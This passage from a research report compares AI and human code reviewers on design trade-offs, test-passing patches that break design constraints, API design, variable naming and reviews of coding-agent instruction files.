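These rules favour concerns that authors dealt with straight away. Hildenbrand's suggestion to merge the duplicated code would probably not qualify, because Kartikey's patch didn't include it.

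In a separate sample of 600 kernel review discussions from 2021 to 2026, an estimated 60 percent contained at least one design trade-off, compared with about a third of the OpenStack reviews that El Zanaty and colleagues read. The kernel figure comes from the majority vote of three language models and uses a broad definition of a trade-off that includes most choices between plausible technical alternatives.

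In the test, each AI reviewer received a patch series and the kernel's code from the time of the review. The instructions asked for design tensions or trade-offs, so the low scores can't be due to a prompt that favours bugs. Three models (GPT-6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5) then compared the reviewers' findings with the known trade-offs. They gave 1 point for an exact match, half a point for a partial match and none for a miss. On a sample of 100 comparisons, their average scores had a correlation of 0.945 with those of two human evaluators.

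A decision case may not match the reasons the reviewers gave. Zhou and colleagues describe the choice in Kartikey's patch as one between speed and responsiveness, because `folio_zero_user()` pauses regularly to let other tasks run. Neither Hildenbrand nor Salvador mentioned responsiveness in the discussion. If the benchmark's answers contain similar reinterpretations, an AI reviewer could give the human reviewers' actual reasons and still lose points.

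### How well the AI reviewers did

The following results all come from GPT-5.6 Luna, so they compare tools rather than models. F1 combines precision and recall into one score that is high only if both are high.

| AI reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, an open-source coding agent | 13.6% | 23.6% | 0.173 |
| Codex | 17.3% | 27.2% | 0.211 |
| OpenCodeReview, a specialized reviewer | 8.7% | 27.4% | 0.132 |
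| Sashiko, the Linux Foundation's kernel reviewer | 15.1% | 36.3% | 0.213 |
| DesignLore, the researchers' own method | 18.9% | 41.1% | 0.259 |

DesignLore adds to OpenCode a collection of decision cases from 2021 to 2024 and a procedure for using them. It raised recall from 24 to 41 percent and the cost of a review from 3.3 to 5 cents. Building the collection cost another $325. The same extraction process produced both this collection and the benchmark, which may have given DesignLore some advantage.

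The low precision figures are hard to interpret because each patch series has only about one known trade-off, and other valid comments don't count as correct.

Zhou and colleagues also compared four models using Sashiko and DesignLore:

| Model | Recall with Sashiko | Recall with DesignLore |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.8% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.3% | 41.1% |
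| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 50.9% | 64.9% |

DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash did much better than the others, but it was also one of the three judges and had helped check the benchmark. It may have favoured findings worded like its own. Zhou and colleagues used the newer GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 only as judges, and these models might do better as reviewers.

The results don't include separate scores for different types of design concern. An AI reviewer may be better at spotting a slow function than a badly placed one, and these averages would hide the difference.

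### Patches that pass their tests but break design rules

Design decisions from past reviews can also help researchers judge code that AI has written. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, a group that includes several of the kernel researchers, built a tool called DesignHunter for this purpose. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads review comments from GitHub, six at a time, and extracts design suggestions and the reasons for them.
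2. DesignHunter compares the first and final versions of the code to find out whether the author adopted each suggestion.
3. It merges suggestions about the same problem into a design constraint, which lists the possible solutions, when each one applies, and example code.

Two experienced developers judged 90 percent of 374 sampled constraints valid. Yu and colleagues then matched constraints to tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks that score coding agents by whether their patches pass tests. After people checked every match, 1,787 constraints remained for 495 tasks in six open-source projects.

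Three language models voted on whether each patch obeyed a constraint, broke it, or was not subject to it. Their verdicts matched human judgements in 81 percent of a sample.

The agents passed the tests on 70 to 77 percent of the Verified tasks and on 13 to 43 percent of the harder Pro tasks. Depending on the agent, 35 to 53 percent of the passing patches had applicable constraints and obeyed them all. The rest either broke a constraint or had none that applied, and the published figures don't separate the two groups. If the split was the same as among all patches, roughly 35 to 44 percent of passing patches broke at least one constraint.

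Yu and colleagues found almost no relation between passing the tests and obeying the constraints. They tested only models from 2025, such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

In one case from Django, a web framework, some database searches returned duplicate results. The first fix added a call to `distinct()`, which removes duplicates. It passed the tests, but developers withdrew it after finding it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL. About ten years later, reviewers compared three solutions and chose `Exists()`. When Yu and colleagues gave the problem to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it used `distinct()` and passed all the tests. A reviewer who knew about the earlier attempt would have rejected the patch.

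### Interfaces that other programs depend on

Design mistakes in an API are especially hard to correct because its author often doesn't control the programs that use it. Macvean, Maly and Daughtry (2016), in *API Design Reviews at Scale*, give the example of a misspelled button label. Changing "subbmit" to "submit" is unlikely to cause trouble, even if 50 million people use the button. Correcting the same misspelling in an API will break every program that uses the old spelling, unless the API's owner keeps the old version working or the programs' developers update their code.

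Changing a return value can do subtler damage. `check_coupon` returns the amount saved. If it returned the new total instead, other programs that call it would keep running but would show customers savings that are far too high.

Google began reviewing API designs in 2012, partly because its APIs had become inconsistent. When a program created a new item, one API might return the item, another a reference to it, and a third a promise to create it. According to Macvean and colleagues, the reviewers check things such as names, error messages, the level of abstraction, and common patterns like splitting long lists into pages. They also read sample code that uses the API and compare the design with Google's other APIs. Google says its reviewers approach an API as a "naïve user" would.

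Of the 39 API owners who answered a survey, 35 thought the review had improved their API. Some complained of contradictory advice. For example, the recommended format for page markers changed from text to raw bytes and back while one team was building its API.

Google has since written down many of its expectations as rules called API Improvement Proposals. *API Governance at Scale* (Ahmad, Geewax and colleagues, 2024) describes these rules and a linter that checks whether an API follows them.

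AI is good at applying rules like these. In *The Perfection Paradox*, Ahmad, Macvean and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on the rules and had it design an API for a children's social media platform. Sixteen experts compared its design with two by software engineers, without knowing which was which, and rated the AI's higher on 10 of 11 measures, including consistency (3.5 out of 5, against about 3.1 for each human design).

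The experts were more critical in their written comments. One objected that the API treated likes and comments the same way, although a large system has to store and update them differently. The design also gave parents no way to block certain kinds of content. The written requirements didn't explicitly mention blocking, but they did include parental monitoring. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the design's polish made such problems harder for the experts to notice. If so, human reviewers may need to look more closely at AI-written APIs that seem tidy.

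AI also has trouble with changes to existing APIs. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tests whether models can write code for APIs that differ from the versions they learned. Models had the most difficulty with modified APIs, such as those with new parameters or a different order of arguments. With the new documentation in the prompt, the models adopted the change in 87 percent of cases, but the code ran in only 58 percent. The models seem to have kept using the old parameters. An AI reviewer that also relies on the old version of an API could approve an outdated call.

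The errors that a function reports are part of its interface too. In another Django task that Yu and colleagues studied, a constraint required `lock()` to catch only `BlockingIOError`, the error raised when another program has already locked the file. An agent's patch caught every `OSError`, a much broader group, so existing programs that relied on the other errors would no longer receive them.

These tests all had models write code, and a model might catch a mistake in someone else's API that it would make in its own. The closest evidence on reviewing is from c-CRAB, where AI reviewers did poorly in the design category, which includes parameters and return values.

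### Is missing context to blame?

Researchers often blame missing context when AI reviewers do poorly on design, as in the studies of c-CRAB and Meta's reviewer. In Wang, Li and colleagues' survey of 65 people, *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026), practitioners also listed dependence on project context among the drawbacks of using AI for design, although they valued its help in catching design flaws early.

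*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues nearly the opposite. It points out that an agent can have a full file, all the tests, the project's documentation and the history of every changed function available at once, while a human reviewer reads a diff. On this view, agents should have an advantage on the concerns that require wide knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues' results allow a more direct test, because they added the parts of DesignLore to OpenCode one at a time:

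| What OpenCode had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch and the kernel's code | 13.6% | 23.6% | 0.173 |
| Also past decision cases | 15.9% | 21.7% | 0.184 |
| Also an index of the cases by type of code | 17.9% | 20.7% | 0.192 |
| Also a procedure for planning and checking | 18.9% | 41.1% | 0.259 |

Access to past decisions improved precision but not recall. Recall fell by about two of the 79 trade-offs, which may be due to chance. Recall doubled only when the agent also had to use the past cases to list possible concerns and then check each one against the current code.

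Zhou and colleagues didn't test the procedure without the history, so their results don't show whether the history was essential. It may have been, because it told the agent what to look for. Or the agent may have mainly needed to work more systematically, in which case a similar procedure without the history would have done almost as well.

Past discussions also have limits as a guide. Only about a third of the discussions in the larger sample revisited a problem from an earlier one, though the researchers think this is an underestimate. The gain may also be smaller for more capable agents. Adding DesignLore raised the F1 score of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 by only 3.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for OpenCode.

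Yu and colleagues let agents write a patch, then gave them the design constraints for the task and had them revise it. The share of patches that broke a constraint fell only from 37 to 31 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 40 to 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model except GPT-5, the revised patches also passed fewer tests than the originals.

In one case, the agent learned that it should reuse the project's existing code for finding minimum and maximum values. Its revised patch did so but still fell back on its own version in some situations. Some of the other remaining violations may be errors by the language models that judged the patches. Still, if agents often fail to follow a rule they have just read, an AI reviewer that quotes the right rule may not be enough to get the design fixed. Teams that write their design rules into an agent's instruction file may have the same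 problem.

Two broader benchmarks found little benefit from extra context, but neither tests this explanation well. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) gave eight models 350 pull requests. With the diff and a short summary, the models found 15 to 31 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised, and all eight did worse when Kumar added information from the surrounding code. But the whole input was only about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words), so the additions may have left less room for the diff. No version of the input included past decisions or design rules.

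For *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,505 valid review comments and recorded how much of the code a reviewer would need to see to make each one. Half required only the diff, and 15 percent required other files or information about the pull request. When the researchers added the three most similar pieces of code from the repository, recall barely changed for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Code that looks similar to a patch may not be the code a reviewer needs. The benchmark covers all kinds of comments, so a benefit for design comments alone could be hard to see.

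### Judging refactorings

An AI reviewer that only has to choose between two designs doesn't need to find the problem itself. In *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026) gave 146 pairs of Java code, from before and after a refactoring, to ChatGPT 5-mini and LLaMA 4 Scout. Programmers had moved part of a function into a new function in 84 pairs and renamed a variable in the other 62. The models did not see the rest of the program.

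ChatGPT 5-mini preferred the refactored version in 91.8 percent of the pairs, and LLaMA 4 Scout in 82.9 percent. Amorim and colleagues report these figures as agreement with human reviewers because they counted the refactored version as the human choice in every pair. A model that always preferred refactored code would score 100 percent, and so would one that always picked the second version, because the refactored code always came second. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that the models can tell a good refactoring from a bad one.

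In 33 pairs, at least one model didn't prefer the refactored version. Amorim and colleagues attributed 13 of these cases to missing context, such as data that a new function needed from elsewhere in the program. They attributed another 10 to misunderstandings of what the code did, and 8 to a preference for tidy style or names.

Disagreements occurred in 29 percent of the pairs with a new function and 15 percent of those with a renamed variable. This fits the idea that judging structure requires more knowledge of the surrounding code than judging a local name does. Amorim and colleagues could have tested this by showing the models the rest of the program and asking again, but they did not.

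## Variable, function and class names

CodeRabbit seems to comment on names far less often than people do, even though names should be among the easier design concerns for an AI reviewer to raise, since readers can often judge them from a few lines of code. Reviewers at Microsoft suggested better names in about 9 percent of their discussions, while only 5 of the 31,073 CodeRabbit comments with replies are labelled as being about naming. The labelling probably explains part of this gap. Language models also readily suggest new names when asked, so the low count doesn't show that they can't. A more serious weakness is that a misleading name can make a model misunderstand what the code does.

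### Why reviewers object to names

Some names are too vague. In *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) describe a change at Microsoft in which a developer had named two parameters `res` and `str`. The code worked, but a reviewer objected that the names didn't convey what the parameters meant. The developer renamed them `queryResults` and `queryStrings`.

Other names are clear but don't fit the project. *How are We Detecting Inconsistent Method Names?* (2023) gives an example from the search engine Elasticsearch, where a reviewer wanted `getRealmRef()` shortened to `realmRef()`. The longer name follows a common Java convention, but the reviewer wanted a different one. A third kind of name, such as `check_coupon` in the discount example, is clear and conventional but misdescribes what the code does.

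Experiments support the first objection. *Towards a Model to Appraise and Suggest Identifier Names* (2021) reports that Lawrie and colleagues found abbreviations harder to understand than full words. In *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2019) had programmers look for defects in code whose names were words, abbreviations or single letters. The programmers found defects faster when the names were words. *IDEAL* (Peruma, Arnaoudova and Newman, 2021) cites the study as showing an improvement of about 19 percent.

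In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (2018), 88 Java developers searched for errors in short pieces of code. They found semantic errors about 14 percent faster when the names were longer and more descriptive. The advantage disappeared for syntax errors, which a person can spot without understanding the code. Descriptive names should therefore help most when readers need to understand the code, as reviewers do.

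Short names are sometimes fine. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021) summarizes a survey in which programmers strongly associated certain letters with certain types and meanings. Most programmers recognize `i` as a loop counter, for instance, so a reviewer who objected to every short name would often be wrong.

Misleading names can cancel the benefit of using words instead of single letters. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to work out what six functions did, with either the original names or single letters. For three of the functions, the original names gave no significant advantage. They attributed this to poor and even misleading names, but with only nine participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

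Arnaoudova and colleagues catalogued names that contradict the code, such as a "get" function that returns nothing or a singular name for a list. They call these linguistic anti-patterns. Peruma and colleagues built a tool that uses fixed rules to find such names in Java and C# programs. It flagged 13,740 names in four open-source programs, and the researchers confirmed 1,567 of the 2,019 they checked. The tool did well on checks that only compare a name with the type of value returned, but badly on checks that compare the meanings of words. For example, it flagged `GetCompletionResult` because it treated "get" and "result" as opposites.

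*How are identifiers named in open source software?* (2014) reports that Butler and colleagues found a statistical association between flawed names and warnings from FindBugs, a program that searches Java code for likely bugs. This doesn't prove that bad names cause bugs, because a programmer in a hurry may produce both, and some FindBugs warnings are false alarms.

### How rarely two programmers choose the same name

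A reviewer who would have chosen a different name doesn't necessarily have a good reason to object. In *How Developers Choose Names*, Feitelson and colleagues asked 334 people to name variables and functions in programming scenarios, then estimated how likely two people were to choose the same name.

The estimate squares the share of people who chose each name and adds the results. Suppose ten programmers suggest a new name for `check_coupon`. Five choose `apply_coupon`, three choose `apply_discount` and two choose `redeem_coupon`. The chance that two programmers would agree is then 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38 percent.

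Across 47 naming tasks, the median chance that two developers would choose the same name was 6.9 percent. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) repeated the experiments and found a median of 6.0 percent. Yet most developers usually understood whichever name someone had chosen, so many different names can be good enough.

People often choose different names for the same thing, so a useful naming comment has to explain what is wrong with the current name. "I'd call this `redeem_coupon`" may be only a preference, while "this name hides that the function changes the order" gives the author a reason to act. Low agreement on names is also a reason for studies of recall to match reviewers' objections and ignore the names they propose.

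Automatic detectors have had the same difficulty. *Deep Learning-Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names* (2025) tested five of them on realistic data. Four generated a name for a function and compared it with the existing one. They often failed because the generated names were poor or the formula for comparing names didn't work well. The fifth was based on the assumption that functions with similar code should have similar names, which isn't always true.

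### Counting comments about names

Allamanis and colleagues read 169 randomly chosen reviews from 2014 at Microsoft, with 1,093 discussion threads. Nine percent of the threads included a suggestion for a better name, and 24 percent of the reviews contained at least one such thread (95 percent confidence interval, 17 to 31 percent). Only 1 percent of 1,000 commit messages (notes that describe saved changes) from open-source projects mentioned renaming. The two samples come from different projects, and programmers don't mention every renaming, but the gap suggests that review prompts many name changes. Beller and colleagues found a similar share of identifier changes, close to 9 percent, among the review edits they classified.

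If CodeRabbit had commented on names as often as Microsoft's reviewers, about 2,800 of the 31,073 comments would have been about naming. There are several reasons why the count of five may be too low:

- **Single labels.** Allamanis and colleagues counted every thread that suggested a better name, whatever else it discussed. GPT-5.1 gave each CodeRabbit comment only one label, so a comment that proposed moving and renaming a function would probably count as organization of code.
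- **A narrow definition.** The naming label is meant for names that break a convention, which `check_coupon` doesn't.
- **Missing replies.** The study includes only comments that a developer answered. Renaming a variable takes seconds, and a developer who agrees may simply do it.
- **Product settings.** CodeRabbit's default profile leaves out many minor suggestions, and the linters that teams run before review may already have caught names that break a convention.

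None of these seems enough to explain the whole gap by itself. GPT-5.1, for example, doesn't seem to have applied the definition strictly. Lin and colleagues quote a naming comment that asked for `testGetApplication_success` to become `testGetOrders_success` because the test now did something else, so the old name was out of date but didn't break a convention. Naming comments might also have ended up under documentation or visual representation, but those contain only 1,438 comments together. Even if all of them were about names, the total would be less than 5 percent of the sample.

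Not every project had turned off minor suggestions. CodeRabbit's suggestion to condense test lines into a loop carried the heading "Nitpick (assertive)", which refers to the profile that makes it comment more. Lin and colleagues leave open whether CodeRabbit had few chances to comment on names or missed the ones it had. Developers accepted three of the five naming comments, but five is far too few to show whether developers welcome such comments.

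Other studies suggest that CodeRabbit's total of five comments isn't typical of AI reviewers. Zhong and colleagues also used a separate naming category and found no significant difference in it between AI and human reviews of human-written code. If AI reviewers had almost never mentioned names, the study would probably have detected a difference. However, its category was just as narrow, so we can infer little from this result about misleading names.

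### Suggesting a name and noticing a bad one

To write a useful naming comment, an AI reviewer has to notice that a name is bad enough to mention and suggest a better one. Tests of name repair measure only the ability to suggest a better name, because the researchers tell the model which name to replace.

*Neural Variable Name Repair* (Bagade, Baraya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could supply one hidden variable name in each of 200 C++ functions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, produced the original name in 6.1 percent of cases. Three worked examples in the prompt raised this to 10.4 percent. After training on about 31,000 similar functions, the model reached 43.1 percent, and using a second model to rerank its suggestions raised this to 46 percent.

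The untrained model's exact-match rate of 6.1 percent is close to the 6.9 percent chance that two developers would choose the same name. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, since some of the hidden names were easy ones such as `i` and `count`. Exact matching is also a harsh test, because another name may be just as good. However, the untrained model tended to suggest vague names such as `data` or `value` even when the code pointed to something more specific.

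In *Exploring Large Language Models for Analyzing and Improving Method Names*, Larsen, Wong and Peruma (2025) gave four models 496 functions from scientific notebooks (documents that mix Python code with text and results). The prompt asked each model to judge the function's name and correct it if necessary.

| Model | Names left unchanged | Average length of changed names, before and after |
|---|---|---|
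| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.3% | 10.9 → 18.0 characters |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 32.3% | 10.9 → 19.8 characters |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 27.4% | 11.3 → 20.0 characters |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.1% | 11.7 → 22.6 characters |

The models often added a verb, for example by changing `variance` to `calculate_variance`. A few changes were more substantial. DeepSeek, for instance, proposed renaming `update` to `train_model`. All four models gave the same final name for only 78 of the 496 functions.

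So these models, all much older than the best available in December 2026, could criticize names when asked. But they disagreed so much about which names to change that their judgement can't have been reliable. Llama recommended changing 93 percent of the names, and a reviewer that did the same on every pull request would be too annoying to use. Vendors therefore have a good reason to tell their tools to leave names alone, and when a tool doesn't comment on names, that may reflect the vendor's choice more than the model's ability.

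A fairer test would give a reviewer ordinary code with one bad name and no hint that anything is wrong. Allamanis and colleagues came close in 2014 with Naturalize, a program that learned which names were usual in a project. They replaced one name in a piece of code with a name that didn't occur in the project, then had Naturalize list the names that most needed attention. The replacement was among the first seven in 64.2 percent of cases. Spotting an unfamiliar name is easier than noticing `check_coupon`, though, because a misleading name can consist entirely of words that are common in the project.

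### When the reviewer believes the name

Suppose that another pull request adds refunds to the online shop:

```python
# refunds.py
def validate_refund(order, amount):
    if amount > order.total:
        amount = order.total
    order.refunded = amount
    save(order)

def refund(order, amount):
    validate_refund(order, amount)
    send_money(order.customer, amount)
```

`validate_refund` never rejects a refund, although its name implies that it stops invalid ones. If the amount is too high, the function lowers its own copy and records the lower figure. In Python, this doesn't change the `amount` in `refund`, so the shop sends the customer the original sum. If an employee types 500 instead of 50 for a 50-euro order, the shop will send the customer 500 euros and its records will show a refund of 50.

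A reviewer that trusts the name `validate_refund` will read `refund` as two sensible steps, a check followed by a payment. It may look at the body of `validate_refund` and take the comparison with the order's total as confirmation. It would then miss the naming fault, because the code seems to match the name, and the bug, because the amount seems to have been checked. If the function were called `record_refund`, a reader would be more likely to ask where the shop checks the amount.

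This naming fault, a validation function that neither returns a result nor raises an error, is one of Arnaoudova's anti-patterns. Peruma and colleagues' tool found 446 apparent cases in the four programs. They checked 166 of these, and 165 were real. A simple rule can therefore catch some misleading names without any understanding of the code, but this one would miss `check_coupon` because that function returns a result, the amount saved.

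Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested how far models rely on names, a tendency they call "lexical superstition". They renamed variables and functions consistently, without changing what the programs did. One version used neutral labels such as `func0` and `var0`, and another used names from an unrelated program. The models then chose which of two descriptions fitted the code, the correct one or the one for the program that had supplied the names, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

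| Model | Original names | Neutral labels | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did practically as well with neutral labels as with the original names, so they could work out what the code did without help from the names. When the names were misleading, the same three chose the wrong description in 21 to 27 percent of cases, so the names must have outweighed evidence in the code that the models were able to use.

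Names also influenced the code that models wrote. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the beginning of a function that calculates how far numbers lie from their average. The model completed the function correctly with the original names and with neutral ones. When they named the function `even_odd_count`, it wrote code that counted even and odd numbers, although the lines it had been given calculated an average.

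Names mattered much less when the surrounding code showed the answer. In a further test, three models had to identify a variable's type, such as text or a number, from code that made the type clear. Renaming the variable changed their accuracy by at most about three percentage points, and did not always lower it. A misleading name may therefore do little to hide a local defect. It is more dangerous when the reviewer has to judge the purpose of a whole function, as with `validate_refund`.

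Shen and colleagues warned models that someone might have altered the names and asked them to substitute neutral labels before summarizing the code. Some summaries improved, but the models still did worse than with the original names. The models did well when the researchers removed the names beforehand, so a review tool could hide a function's name, have a model describe the code and compare the description with the name. The study didn't test this, and neutral labels would remove useful information.

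Names can mislead people too. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared how well small models and 50 computer science students predicted what a function would return. Misleading names lowered the students' accuracy from 40.5 to 38.0 percent. They lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 63.8 to 51.8 percent, although meaningless names had not affected it. The most experienced students scored 55.6 percent with misleading names and 40.5 percent with the original ones, while beginners did worse with misleading names. Perhaps experienced programmers stop trusting names once they notice that some are wrong, but the groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance.

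All of these models are old or small, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. But in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, the model carried over plausible but wrong names when it was asked to turn deliberately obscured code into a readable version. None of these studies tested models on reviewing pull requests. The closest evidence from code review is the Selenium case in CRBugBench, where a description and a code comment misled every model.

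### Names in repositories with AI-written code

As AI writes more code, reviewers may see fewer names like `res` and `str`. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) compared two groups of public GitHub repositories created in September 2025. Repositories in the first group had at least one commit message that mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek, and those in the second had none. Names were longer on average in the first group in all six programming languages. Function names averaged 16.0 characters against 13.7 in Python, and 14.5 against 11.8 in Java.

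The first group also followed each language's usual style more closely. Python programmers normally join the words in a function name with underscores, and 80 percent of the first group's function names followed this style, compared with 73 percent of the other group's.

Names have also become more alike. Tamura and Tsugawa described each repository's naming style with 27 measurements, such as the average length of names and the share that contain digits, and calculated the distances between repositories. For Python, the average distance fell by about 20 percent between repositories created in early 2023 and those created in the third quarter of 2025. The most recent repositories in the other five languages were also more similar, though the timing of the change varied.

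These comparisons don't prove that AI caused the changes. A commit message may mention Claude because the program uses Claude, and many people use AI without saying so. Repositories in the two groups may also differ in size or purpose. But the longer names fit Larsen and colleagues' results, in which all four models lengthened the names they changed by at least 65 percent.

If AI-written code follows conventions more closely, reviewers will have less reason to comment on style, and a low count of naming comments will be harder to interpret. However, none of the 27 measurements shows whether a name is accurate. `validate_refund` is descriptive, starts with a verb and follows Python's conventions, so it would look good on all of these measures even if the function did something else.

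## Reviews of the instruction files that steer coding agents

Teams write files like `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` to tell coding agents how to work on a project. An objection that the project doesn't need a certain rule is harder to settle than an objection to a name like `validate_refund`, which a reviewer can check against the code, because the need for a rule depends on what the team wants. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang and colleagues found that people who reviewed these files most often pointed out missing content, while AI reviewers most often commented on formatting. Three AI reviewers together found only 6.9 percent of the concerns that people had raised. However, the tools ran in their standard review modes, which favour serious problems in code, so the result doesn't show that AI models can't raise these concerns.

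### Rules that no test can check

`AGENTS.md` began as a file for Codex and later became an open format, according to *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026). `CLAUDE.md` is the equivalent for Claude Code. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found at least one of the two files in 26.3 percent of them. The median project's instructions were 818 words long. They mostly covered code conventions, build commands and how the agent should work. Some also covered code review, but projects disagreed about style: 7.0 percent of the files with review rules included an instruction to check it, and 7.7 percent included an instruction not to nitpick it.

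A reviewer can verify parts of such a file by running a command or looking for a directory, but rules are harder to judge. Suppose someone adds this line to the online shop's `AGENTS.md`: "Payment code must never raise an error." A coding agent that follows it might well write a function like `validate_refund`, which silently lowers an excessive refund instead of rejecting it. Adding the line breaks no tests because it changes no code, and its effects appear in the code the agent writes later.

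A reviewer has to know why the team adopted a rule to decide whether it is still needed. Zarzycki found that 74 percent of directives had no stated reason, and only about one project in ten cited an incident or other evidence for any of its rules. Unnecessary rules also have a cost. Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Gloaguen and others in which instruction files made agents over 20 percent more expensive to run without significantly improving their success rate. Zarzycki, however, describes the evidence on the files' benefits as mixed.

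### Most changes got no real review

Yang and colleagues collected 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files in 2,246 GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. The data run to April 2026. About a third of the pull requests showed explicit signs that AI had written or helped write them, and 69 percent also changed other files, usually code.

| What reviewers did | Pull requests | Share |
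|---|---|---|
| No person or AI commented | 721 | 25.1% |
| Commented, but not on the instruction file | 949 | 33.1% |
| Commented on the instruction file without raising a concern | 408 | 14.2% |
| Raised at least one concern about the instruction file | 792 | 27.6% |

Yang and colleagues report that 71.9 percent of the changes received no substantive review (72.4 percent by the counts above). The true figure is probably higher, because they included only pull requests with a comment from a bot or a person other than the author.

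When human reviewers raised no concern, they typically just approved the change, and these approvals made up 18.9 percent of their comments. AI reviewers typically summarised the change file by file, and these summaries made up 39.5 percent of their comments. The author can't tell from such a summary whether anything is wrong, though it looks more thorough than "LGTM" (looks good to me).

### Sixteen kinds of concern

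Two researchers developed 16 categories from the comments on about 300 pull requests. They then labelled nearly all the comments independently, seeing only the comments and the changed text. They added the reviewers' identities after finalising the labels. This should have kept their expectations about AI from affecting the results, although a file-by-file summary is easy to recognise as an AI's work. They agreed closely on whether a comment raised any concern (a kappa of 0.92) and fairly well on which one (0.72 on average).

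| Category | What the reviewer questions | Human comments | AI comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | spelling, grammar, layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |
| Executability | commands, paths or links that don't work | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Consistency | conflicts with other rules or project files | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Factual accuracy | false statements about the project | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Staleness | content that used to be right | 2.8% | 0.2% |
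| Fabrication | files or commands that never existed | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Conciseness | repetition and wordiness | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | rules too vague to act on | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Completeness | missing rules, steps or examples | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| Loading | whether the agent will find and load the rule | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Mechanism | rules that a linter should enforce instead | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Security | secrets, excessive permissions | 1.6% | 1.8% |
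| Placement | content in the wrong file | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Audience | content meant for people, not agents | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Triviality | content of no practical use | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Overreach | whether the rule should exist at all | 3.9% | 0.2% |

These percentages include comments that raised no concern, which were more common among AI reviewers. Without those comments, completeness makes up about 33 percent of human comments and 9 percent of AI comments, and formatting makes up about 4 percent of human comments and 33 percent of AI comments.

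The last four categories cover whether content belongs in the file. They make up about 14 percent of human comments and 1.5 percent of AI comments. In the Java framework Quarkus, a reviewer asked about one rule, "are we certain we want AIs to be using onlyIf?" A reviewer at the video-conferencing project Jitsi objected that a passage "just lists dependencies". Some of these concerns resemble design concerns about code. Asking to move a rule to another file is much like asking to move the discount function out of `emails.py`, and asking whether a rule should exist is like asking whether the shop should have built its own discount system.

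This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between human and AI reviewers. AI reviewers often comment within minutes, and a person who sees that an AI has already reported a typo has no reason to report it again. About half of the pull requests with a human reviewer and at least one comment on the instruction file also had an AI reviewer, so some of the human comments may cover only problems the AI had not already reported.

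Yang and colleagues also looked at 139 pull requests in which AI had written an instruction file and both a person and an AI had reviewed it. In 109 of them (78 percent), the person raised a concern that the AI missed. To tell which reviewer was more thorough, one would also need to know how often the AI raised a valid concern that the person missed.

### The recovery test

AI reviewers may leave out concerns that they could raise if asked. Yang and colleagues therefore ran three tools on 446 of the pull requests and counted how many of the human reviewers' 1,912 concerns each tool found. Two people had first checked the concerns against the code, the discussion and the author's later edits, and had rejected only 25 of the original 1,987 as mistaken.

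Each tool could read the full repository, but the researchers turned off web access and removed much of the git history (the record of earlier changes) so that the tools couldn't look up what happened next.

| AI reviewer | Model | Concerns found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 75 | 3.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 3.2% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 25 | 1.3% |
| All three together | | 132 | 6.9% |

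The tools missed substantive concerns. Where the outcome was known, authors had acted on 71 percent of the concerns that all three missed, compared with 55 percent of those that at least one found.

Sometimes a tool endorsed the mistake. In Microsoft's Azure library for the Go language, an instruction file referred to a `services/` directory that didn't exist. A human reviewer pointed this out, but OpenCode praised the file for its "correct folder structure".

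Yang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is specific to instruction files, since scores on c-CRAB are much higher. But c-CRAB kept only concerns that a test could check, and Meta's existing reviewer did about as badly on the company's benchmark of ordinary code as Claude Code did on instruction files.

### Are AI reviewers "structurally blind"?

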